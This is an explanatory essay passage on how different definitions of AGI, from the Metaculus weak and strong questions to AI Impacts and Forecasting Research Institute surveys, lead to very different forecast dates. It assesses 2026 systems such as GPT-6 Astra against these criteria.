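The programming test uses interview-level problems from APPS, a collection that Hendrycks and others published in 2021. The system must solve 90% of them on the first attempt, and a solution counts only if the program passes every check. The first-attempt rule matters because a system with an independent 70% chance of success on each try would solve about 97% of the problems if it could make three attempts and submit the best one, but only 70% under this rule. Most adults can't program, so the relevant reference group is professional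 programmers, but the criteria give no percentile for them. A first-attempt score of 90% is probably above the median programmer's, though it isn't known by how much.

The knowledge and programming tests are both newer than the question, so Metaculus must have revised the criteria after August 2020. Forecasts from the question's first weeks can't have been about these exact tests.

A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers can also settle the strong question. So can a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts, which doesn't require a dispute as it does in the weak question.

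### Which human level each test implies

The human levels in this table are approximate. Only the SAT criterion names a percentile.

| Question and test | Pass mark | Approximate human level | Reference group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: Turing test | fool half the judges | no percentile | anyone who can chat in writing |
| Weak: Winograd schemas | 90% correct | typical or slightly below | fluent readers |
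| Weak: SAT mathematics | 75th percentile | 75th percentile | students who sit the SAT |
| Weak: *Montezuma's Revenge* | all 24 rooms in under 100 hours | unknown, perhaps typical | adults with time to practise |
| Strong: Turing test | not specified | no percentile | people who can convince expert questioners |
| Strong: model car | satisfactory assembly | competent hobbyist | people who build model kits |
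| Strong: MMLU | 90% on average | about the 95th percentile in each subject | candidates in each field's exams |
| Strong: APPS | 90% on the first attempt | probably above the median | professional programmers |

The weak question is therefore an imperfect test of median ability. Three in four SAT candidates fail the mathematics, so at most one in four could pass all four tests, and a weak AGI with only average mathematical ability would fail the SAT test. The tests also leave out most of what a typical person can do, such as learning an office job or planning a family's move to another city, so a system could pass all four without being weak AGI.

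The strong question raises the required skill in knowledge and probably in programming, but it also makes the Turing test harder and adds physical work. Any of these changes could delay the strong question's resolution. If assembling the model car turned out to be the last obstacle, the delay would be evidence about robotics, but only weak evidence of how long machines take to get from typical to exceptional thinking.

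The strong question also requires less than strong AGI. No test on its list requires a new theorem or a great novel, and none takes months of work. The list also leaves out *Montezuma's Revenge*, which is on the weak list and is the only test on either list in which a system has to improve at something through practice. A system could therefore in principle satisfy the strong question before the weak one.

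Readers disagree widely about how demanding the strong list is. Andy Matuschak writes in his online notes that a Metaculus list, apparently this one, looks more like weak superintelligence than AGI. He calls GPT-4 a "weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it did at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a system unable to develop new capabilities of its own could satisfy the strong question. Traders there gave a 76% chance that the system that satisfied the question would not deserve the name AGI, although only seven people had traded. Both views are understandable. No human has expert knowledge of 57 subjects, but a system could have it and still be unable to run a company or develop a medicine, two of the tasks the market's creator had in mind.

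### Whether forecasters answer the label or the criteria

Critics have complained for years that people see a title about AGI and forecast their own idea of AGI. The comments on *Bioweapons are an existential risk* include a small example. A person answering a poll put the chance of AGI by the poll's deadline at perhaps 40%. When another commenter brought up the Metaculus criteria, the first admitted to having read only the poll question and imagined an AI that could do pretty much any intellectual task. The same person thought 50%, or maybe more, was fair for weakly general AI. If many Metaculus forecasters make the same mistake, the community median for the weak question is later than its criteria justify.

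But that was one person in a casual poll. Metaculus awards points according to the written criteria, so its forecasters have a reason to read them, even if the points for such a distant event may take years to arrive. Some clearly do read them. One forecaster's main doubt about the weak question was whether anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in a single system. After DeepMind presented Gato in 2022, a single neural network that could chat, caption images and play Atari games, this forecaster moved the expected date eight years earlier. Someone answering the label alone would not have worried about that combination. The evidence shows that some people answer the label and others answer the written criteria, but not how common each habit is.

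People who quote the forecasts make the mistake too. One draft report presented a Metaculus forecast as the date by which AI would be better than humans at all relevant tasks, though both lists require far less. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* cited the date from the weak question but was to be resolved by agreement among industry experts. As a result, people in that market were betting on at least two different events. One trader bet against it because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the need for a unified system, which are requirements of the Metaculus question, while another objected that industry experts are biased.

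Defenders of the questions argue that the tests matter more in combination than individually. A single system that can hold a conversation, solve mathematics problems and learn a video game could presumably do many other things as well, whereas skill at chess alone is no evidence of skill with language. People usually judge each other the same way, assuming that someone who does well in several unrelated subjects will probably do well in the next one.

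With machines, the inference depends on how the system learned to pass the tests. The criteria require one system, but apart from the SAT limit they don't forbid training it specifically for the tests. A company could take an existing language model and train it further on pronoun puzzles, SAT-style problems and similar video games. The result would be a single neural network that could talk about all of these tasks but might be no better at anything else. When a critic made this point, a defender replied that nobody seemed to have done it, although it already looked possible. That is somewhat reassuring, but a company could still try it for the publicity.

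Metaculus acknowledged the problem when it proposed an annual AGI benchmarking event. It warned that developers may optimise directly for a fixed benchmark, which makes the benchmark less useful as a measure of generality. It suggested changing the tasks every year without telling developers in advance, an approach that resembles Legg's procedure. Passing the existing lists would be fairly good evidence of generality if the system had no special preparation, and much weaker evidence if it was built to pass them, but the criteria count both equally.

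The criteria can also date AGI too late. Someone has to run a suitable Turing test, and even a very capable commercial chatbot might reveal that it is a machine by refusing to discuss chemical weapons. Its makers have little reason to train it to pretend to be human. Under the strong question, a system that could do all office work would not count until it could also assemble a model car.

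## Whether the systems of 2026 meet the lower standard

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing for reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era". He softened this when reporters pressed him. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, though he thought it did. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X, without hedging, that AGI had arrived.

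Neither man named a test. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman was using the definition in OpenAI's charter, but other accounts of his remarks don't mention a definition. Huang's belief can't rest on Astra alone, because he said in March that AGI had already been achieved, as Kahn reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). Nvidia also sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and invested $30 billion in the company in February. That is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere, though it doesn't make his claim false.

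A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed for AGI over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, robot tasks and Nilsson's employment test, which concerns paid jobs. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It also warns against crediting Astra with OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, because a different, unreleased model produced the proof. Weak AGI has to be one system, so the best results of several systems can't be combined to meet the standard.

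Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the society concluded the published evidence does not yet support the claim, but Astra may well have abilities that nobody has tested.

### Astra's results on unfamiliar games

The strongest support for the claim came from a result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, considers both whether a player finishes and how many actions the player needs.

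The human baseline comes from tests of about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. This leaves out people who got stuck, so the baseline is probably somewhat better than a typical person's performance.

Every frontier model scored below 1% on the benchmark when it launched in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the setup that all companies' models share, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a second setup, which keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

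The widely quoted comparison with people comes from the second setup. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. These figures come from a run at the maximum reasoning setting, which scored 98.6%. The 99.9% run used a lower setting. ARC Prize's announcement gives no such comparison for the shared setup.

The second setup is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because a person doesn't lose their train of thought between moves. The shared setup is better for comparing companies' models with each other, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way too. Memory seems to account for most of the gap in scores. Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting with the second setup, while its scores on the shared setup ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

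NVIDIA says its own agent system raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the same benchmark from 30% to 100%. If that result holds up, near-perfect scores are not unique to Astra and are partly due to the software around the model.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. ARC Prize had said at the benchmark's launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not raising the bar after a machine had cleared it. Publicity for the benchmark was less careful. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* presented it as an alarm.

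### The four tests of the weak question

The Metaculus weak question at least names its tests, so it is possible to check them one at a time.

The best controlled evidence on the Turing test comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Interrogators chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. They chose Meta's Llama model, which had been instructed to adopt a persona, 56% of the time. The rate was 45% among students and 65% among online participants, so the result depends a good deal on who is judging.

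A Finnish experiment, *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), used a language and culture that the researchers expected to make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges' final verdict was right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. The model met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance. But the sample is so small that judges who were really right two-thirds of the time could plausibly have produced the same result.

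The Loebner format that Metaculus names is harder than the five-minute version because each conversation lasted 25 minutes and the judges were trying to expose the machine. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that one large study showed only that AI can be optimised for a very simple version of the test, in which people also do badly. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) picked this test as the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. Current models could probably win silver with suitable instructions, but no attempt under those conditions seems to have been published. Forecasters expect a still harder version to take longer, and in October 2025 the estimate on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029.

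**Winograd schemas.** OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 answered 87.5% of WinoGrande questions correctly, just short of the required 90%. Models have improved so much since then that the best would presumably pass. GPT-3's scores near 90%, which some people count as a pass, were on the original, smaller set of schemas. It did much worse on WinoGrande.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that marked the 75th percentile in 2016, so AI systems have probably been able to meet the skill requirement since 2023. The remaining obstacle is the limit on SAT exams in the training data, which developers have no commercial reason to follow.

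According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, claimed that the game Montezuma's Revenge was the only test left. No general model seems to have a published result that meets the criterion.

The requirement is demanding even for specialised programs. *TopoExplore* (2026) compares two programs designed for exploration, which found all 24 rooms in 60% and 62% of runs. The successful runs took a median of 42 to 43 million frames, or about 195 hours of play at 60 frames a second, which is roughly twice the limit. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that a player can finish the first level after visiting only 15 of the rooms, so finishing it is not enough.

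General models do well at games that require similar exploration. In a dungeon game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), where players have to remember rooms, keys and hazards, Claude Opus 5 matched the best human score in every trial. It needed 2.3 attempts on average, while the best human needed five. *Schema* (2026) reports that Astra visited 113 rooms in a maze laid out on a 16-by-16 grid, although it had tools and a text version of the maze. The Atari game also requires precisely timed jumps, which the system has to control from the screen image. A slow model could probably pause the game to think, since the criteria count only hours of play. It is therefore quite possible that a 2026 model could pass and that nobody has tried properly.

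Metaculus still had the question open in the summer of 2026 and seems not to have announced a resolution since. No one has demonstrated a single system that passes all four tests, and Brockman did not say that Astra can. If judges later decide that it can, the question could resolve to a date as early as September 2026, so the lack of a resolution is weak evidence that no existing system qualifies.

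### Strong exam results and unfinished work

A system could pass all four tests and still be a poor office worker. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and Astra scores much lower on practical tasks than in mathematics. The scores below are OpenAI's own, as reported by AGI Society and Goldstuck.

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
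| FrontierMath Tier 4 | very hard mathematics | 97.6% | not given |
| OSWorld 2.0 | using a computer | 72.6% | not given |
| Agents' Last Exam | complex professional tasks in real software | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | carrying out work on a computer | 41.4% | 18.1% |

The bottom row shows how fast systems are improving and how often the newest one still fails. None of these figures is a human percentile. Most adults have never opened some of the software that professionals use, so a typical person might score below 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. The low scores are good evidence that Astra can't yet replace the people who do this work, but they don't show that it is worse than the median adult.

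GDPval, a test based on real tasks from office occupations, would be more directly relevant to the charter. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra's rank fell on a separate version that covers 44 occupations, according to Elbadil's *جدل GPT-6 Astra*. A model can lose rank because its rivals have improved, so the fall is weak evidence about Astra's absolute skill.

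Marcus offered an explanation for this pattern before the release, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*. Software can check a mathematical proof, and developers can generate endless practice problems with known answers. Neither is possible for military strategy, so success in mathematics may not carry over to it. This fits most of the scores, but it can't be the whole explanation. Software can often check programming work too, yet Astra scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work through a computer's command line. The length and difficulty of the tasks presumably matter as well.

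Ordinary life also includes long, loosely specified projects. *Hurtling through 2026*, written before Astra's release, gives the example of organising a wedding for 100 guests, which many couples do without any training. They have to find a venue within the budget, negotiate with caterers and update the seating chart as people change their minds. *Hurtling through 2026* says that, to its author's knowledge, no AI had planned a wedding from start to finish despite the obvious demand, and it names poor reliability and judgement as the likely obstacles.

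### Looking for a task that Astra fails

A system fails Legg's test if the search team finds a single example of this kind. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a search on Astra. The search would require OpenAI to let the team look inside the model.

The team would probably start by testing learning over time. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* classes Astra as an early form of competent AGI, but acknowledges that the learning its analysts observed lasted only for a single session and that Astra still collaborates unreliably. A human employee has to remember the job from one day to the next. The team could teach Astra an unfamiliar office job over four weeks, correct its mistakes as a manager would, and check whether it retained the corrections.

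Astra can keep written notes, as forgetful people do, but its ARC-AGI-3 scores are some evidence that notes are not enough. Even within a single game, it did much worse when it had only its own notes to carry forward than when the software also preserved its reasoning. Notes for a month of work would have to hold far more. Astra would therefore very probably fail Legg's test, although better software for storing and finding notes might change that without a new model.

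Some complaints about current systems would not count as failures under the lower standard. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the AI researcher Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet. His objection is about how the system gained its abilities, whereas Legg's team would look only at what it can do. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it lacks a creative spark and only does faster what he could do himself. Matching a leading AI researcher is already far beyond the typical person, so his criticism is about strong AGI.

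### Average skill and skill at every task

Astra's skills are uneven, so informed people can look at the same results and disagree about weak AGI. Suppose a system has the following invented percentiles among adults.

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| University mathematics | 99 |
| Translation | 99 |
| Business letters | 95 |
| Following the plot of a film | 60 |
| Learning an office job over a month | 5 |

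The system's average percentile is 71.6, so it is above the typical person "on average". It also beats the median adult at four of the five tasks, which might satisfy a definition that requires "most" tasks. But its lowest percentile is 5, so it fails any definition that requires every task.

Further gains in mathematics could hardly affect any of these verdicts. Raising the mathematics score from 99 to 99.9 adds only 0.18 to the average and doesn't change the lowest score. Raising the long-term learning score from 5 to 50 adds nine points and gives the system at least median skill at everything on the list. For anyone who requires skill at every task, Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath is almost irrelevant, and a modest improvement in long-term learning would matter far more.

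The average also depends on how the tester divides and weights the tasks. Splitting mathematics into 20 subjects would raise it, while weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them would probably lower it, since nearly every job requires people to learn as they work. Work often requires several skills at once. If a project has five parts, and the system's chances of completing them are 99%, 99%, 95%, 95% and 30%, its chance of completing the whole is about 27%, even though its average across the parts is 84%.

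The best systems of 2026 probably meet the lower standard if skill is averaged across common cognitive tasks, though nobody has measured this on a representative set of tasks. They probably don't meet it if the standard applies to every common task separately. Some people would say AGI arrived much earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser also interviewed, treats generality as separate from skill and thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had specifically trained them to do.

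Marcus uses another test, from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. They agreed on ten tasks, and a system that completes eight would be strong evidence of generality. The test allows two failures, but Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus said he would be surprised if Astra managed even five. He bet against AI, so he could win even if a system is weak AGI and fails only tasks that hardly any human can do.

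## How the expected arrival date moves with the definition

GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't meet the lower standard on every task, but Metaculus forecasters think some system will soon pass the weak question's four tests. On 26 October 2026, the community median was 3 September 2027 for the weak question and 8 November 2030 for the strong question. "The Metaculus date for AGI" can therefore differ by about 38 months depending on which question a writer uses.

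Both forecasts are very uncertain. The interquartile range was 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 for the weak question and 26 March 2028 to October 2036 for the strong one. The ranges overlap by about 19 months, so a late weak date and an early strong date are both quite possible.

The range for weak AGI also began in the past. The question resolves to the date a system is first publicly described, so forecasters were giving about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public by 23 September. The obvious candidate is Astra, which OpenAI had launched twenty days earlier. Some of this probability may also come from old forecasts that nobody has updated.

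### How the two Metaculus dates have changed

In 2023 the median forecast for the weak question was January 2026, and that month passed without a resolution. This is only slight evidence that the forecasters were too optimistic, because even a well-judged median is too early half the time. The delay may also be due more to unusual requirements, such as the limit on SAT exams in the training data, than to a lack of skill in AI systems.

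| Date of the forecast | Median, weak question | Median, strong question | Months between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 57 |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | October 2032 | 50 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 38 |

On Metaculus, the weak date moved from October 2027 in early 2025 to April 2027 that August, then back to October 2027 two months later. The strong date hardly changed between early 2025 and the summer of 2026. Longterm Wiki records a median of September 2032 from March 2026. Then, between July and October, the weak median moved almost a year earlier and the strong median almost two years earlier. The launch of Astra is a plausible cause, though the medians alone aren't enough to confirm it.

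The gap between the two medians shrank from 68 months to 38 in a year. In October 2025 the weak date was about 24 months away and the strong date about 92, nearly four times as far. A year later they were about 10 and 48 months away, nearly five times as far. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that forecasters now think the two lists are closer in difficulty. If forecasters expected all AI progress to go faster, both waits would shorten, and the gap in months would shrink even if their view of the two lists had not changed.

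The gap between two medians is also not a forecast of the time between the two events. Suppose there are three equally likely futures (with invented dates):

| Future | Weak date | Strong date | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2027 | 2035 | 8 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2034 | 2036 | 2 years |

The median forecast is 2028 for weak AGI and 2035 for strong AGI, a gap of seven years. But the median forecast for the wait between them is only two years. Finding out how long forecasters expect the wait to be requires asking them directly.

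### Forecasters who date more than one milestone

Shane Legg directly estimates that full AGI will come three to six years after minimal AGI. He puts the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034 by his estimate. He seems not to have given a probability for the three-to-six-year range, so it isn't clear how surprised he would be by a wait of one year or ten.

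Legg's forecast is better evidence about weak and strong AGI than the Metaculus dates, because it comes from one person and his two levels differ mainly in skill. The strong Metaculus question also requires assembling a model car. The Metaculus medians are 38 months apart, near the low end of Legg's range, possibly because the strong question requires less than full AGI. If so, the same forecasters would presumably give a later date for full AGI.

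Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI or machine learning about both AGI and superintelligence. It defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. Only 5.9% thought superintelligence existed.

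The definition clearly mattered to these researchers, but the percentages represent only about 23 people and six people. It is also unclear why six researchers think that a system considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of fields already exists. They may have been thinking of particular fields, such as mathematics.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by which people an AI company could do without. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that a company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. A system could reach either milestone without being even a weak AGI, for example if it was very bad at organising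 events. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which can automate all white-collar work, is much closer to strong AGI.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's central dates were May 2031 for the Automated Coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported them under a headline that gave 2031 as the date for AGI. But *AI Futures Model* (2025), the project's own report, defines the Automated Coder milestone as full automation of coding, which is much narrower than AGI.

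The group has since moved its dates much earlier. In April 2026, group member Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's dates had moved only slightly earlier by August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added new estimation methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed AI development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

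For these forecasters, requiring expert skill in all office work, rather than in AI research alone, barely changes the date, because they expect automated researchers to build the broader system soon afterwards. Someone who doubts that would put the two milestones further apart.

The November update depends heavily on one report, in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any rate between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to undermine their main conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed with the direction of the update but thought it was too large. In *Quickly, There's No Time*,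 he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

Eli Lifland's median for that milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. This shift is about as large as the gap between the two Metaculus medians, even though the forecaster and the definition stayed the same. Forecasts from different months can therefore differ by years because of news alone. The October medians on Metaculus predate this update, so they may be out of date.

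### "Every task" and "every occupation"

The largest differences between dates come from a survey whose two definitions should have produced almost the same answer. AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers about future progress since 2016. It asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when "full automation of labor" will be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

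| Year of the answers | 50% date, every task | 50% date, every occupation | Years between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2022 and 2023 figures are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which covers 2,778 researchers. The 2024 figures are from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but did not publish until September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports.

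In all three surveys, the 50% date for full automation was more than half a century later than the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence. This order makes no sense if people take the definitions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply too. Full automation by any given year must therefore be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by that year, and its 50% date can't be later.

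*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* explains the later date by saying that full automation of labour requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition requires only that the machines "could be built", so it excludes the decades employers might take to replace workers with better machines. Many researchers may have understood the question to include deployment, but their answers are still inconsistent with its wording.

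Another possible reason is that the two wordings bring different examples to mind. A researcher who thinks about "tasks" may imagine translating a document or writing a program, while one who thinks about "occupations" may imagine a surgeon or a nursery teacher and everything that can go wrong in a working day. According to the latest survey paper, the reason for the gap is unclear, though different definitions and ways of asking may contribute.

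Each researcher received only one version of the question, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. The contradiction is between two groups drawn from the same pool, so a difference in expertise is unlikely to explain it. The published medians don't show whether researchers would notice the contradiction or which date they would then change, but asking the same people both questions together would.

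The wording had a much smaller effect on early dates. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% level. The wording therefore misleads someone planning for an early arrival less than someone who quotes only the 50% dates.

AI Impacts also had to combine answers from researchers who, it noted, disagreed a lot. It fitted a gamma distribution, a probability curve that can have a long tail of late dates, so a year like 2116 is less precise than it looks. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded to the latest survey, and the sample probably had too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew names. The answers also predate the AI progress of 2025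 and 2026.

"Every task" is also a very demanding standard by itself. Mowshowitz points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that it includes physical tasks as well as intellectual ones, and that machines have to be both better and cheaper. The survey told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Even so, a strong AGI without good robots would not meet the standard.

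### A strict definition and a cautious panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates than Metaculus. The institute defines AGI as a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful office work and meets a cost limit. In April and May 2026, it asked panellists for the chance that most of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%. If that happened, experts expected it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, expected it in 2047.

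News reports tend to omit that the panel's 2050 date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel gave an 80% chance. The Metaculus medians include the possibility that AGI arrives very late or never. To include that possibility in the panel's date, we need the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. That is halfway between the panel's 50% and 75% levels, which suggests about 2057. This estimate is rough because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers.

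The same adjustment lowers the panel's estimated chance of AGI by 2039 from 25% to about 20%. Metaculus forecasters give a 75% chance that AI will meet the strong question's criteria by October 2036. The panel's definition is stricter, because doing nearly all the work of every office profession is much harder than answering exam questions and writing short programs. But the difference in difficulty would have to be very large to explain the whole gap between the forecasts.

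The panel's date is also later than the survey's 2042 date for high-level machine intelligence, although the survey's definition is stricter in most respects. It includes physical work, covers every task instead of 90% of them, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the panel lets them cost up to five times as much. The panel does require a commercial product and agreement among its own members, which could add a few years. Even so, the less demanding definition has the later date, so something besides the definition must be affecting the answers.

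### The effect of who is forecasting

Comparing how different groups answer the same question can show how much a forecast depends on the forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The medians differ by up to nine years, even though the question doesn't depend on how anyone defines AGI.

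Manifold has a market with the same criteria as the strong Metaculus question, which allows a similar check. In April 2026, Manifold traders expected the first general AI system in 2036, while the Metaculus median in March was September 2032. The difference is similar to the current gap between the weak and strong Metaculus medians. But the Manifold market had little trading, and its "expected" date is presumably an average, which a few very late dates can make much later than the median.

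Some evidence also suggests that the panel underestimates the speed of progress. At the start of its survey, the best AI system could do software tasks of about 1.5 hours at the 80% success rate. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published its three-hour result for Claude Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed, so most of the predicted progress had already happened.

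Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd had also underestimated it in an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. These results are a reason to suspect that the panel's AGI dates are too late, but 18 months of benchmarks are not enough to estimate by how much. The missed January 2026 median is a small piece of evidence that forecasts can also be too early.

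The table lists the main dates from earliest to latest. If the required skill level alone determined these dates, the definitions would become more demanding from top to bottom.

| Forecast | When people made it | Arrival | Demand compared with strong AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak question | October 2026 | median September 2027 | much lower |
| Lifland and colleagues, Top-Expert-Dominating AI | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | about the same |
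| Legg, minimal AGI | December 2025 | 50% by 2028 | much lower |
| Metaculus, strong question | October 2026 | median November 2030 | lower, but with a robot task |
| Legg, full AGI | December 2025 | about 2031–2034 | the same |
| AI Impacts, every task | December 2024 | 50% by 2042 | higher, includes physical work |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | median 2050 if before 2100 | slightly lower, with a cost limit |
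| AI Impacts, every occupation | December 2024 | 50% by 2098 | higher, includes physical work |

Top-Expert-Dominating AI and the panel's AGI are both close to strong AGI, but their forecast arrival dates are decades apart. The timing of the forecasts explains only a little of this gap. In December 2025, well before the METR report, the AI Futures Project's central date for superintelligence was already 2034, sixteen years earlier than the panel's date for a less demanding definition. The two groups mostly disagree about how fast AI will improve.

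Comparing forecasts from the same forecasters therefore gives the best estimate of the definition's effect. Legg's forecast and the Metaculus medians suggest that moving from the weak to the strong standard delays arrival by roughly three to six years. The AI Futures Project's dates suggest that the delay could be shorter if AI speeds up its own development. The gap of more than twenty years between a Metaculus date of 2027 and the panel's 2050 probably comes mostly from the difference in forecasters.

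Some predictions don't give a definition. The last of nine predictions in the October 2026 edition of investor Nathan Benaich's yearly *State of AI Report* is simply "AGI 2027". Benaich checks his predictions each year, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, notes that he requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them, but this one has none. If a system satisfied the weak Metaculus question in September 2027 but could not do a lawyer's job, Benaich could count the prediction as correct, and a reader who expected strong AGI could count it as wrong.

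## How far it is from median to best human performance

Legg and the Metaculus forecasters estimate a gap of roughly three to six years between weak and strong AGI. Whether they are right depends largely on the width of the human range, which is the difference in performance between a typical person and the best one. Suppose AI ability rises by ten points a year on a scale where a typical person scores 100. Strong AGI would then follow weak AGI by about five months if the best person scores 104, or by five years if the best person scores 150.

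Nobody has a scale for measuring the distance from median to best human performance. People who argue about that distance may be thinking of how differently human brains are built, how much more the best people achieve, or how much work developers need to do to get a machine from the median level to the best. Only the developers' work directly determines how long a machine takes to get from one level to the other. Differences in brains and achievements matter as clues to how much work that will be.

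### The case for a narrow range

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the best-known argument that the human range is narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he draws intelligence as a line that has the mouse, the chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near its left end and continues far to the right. He calls the everyday scale, which seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein, parochial, because people only deal socially with other people.

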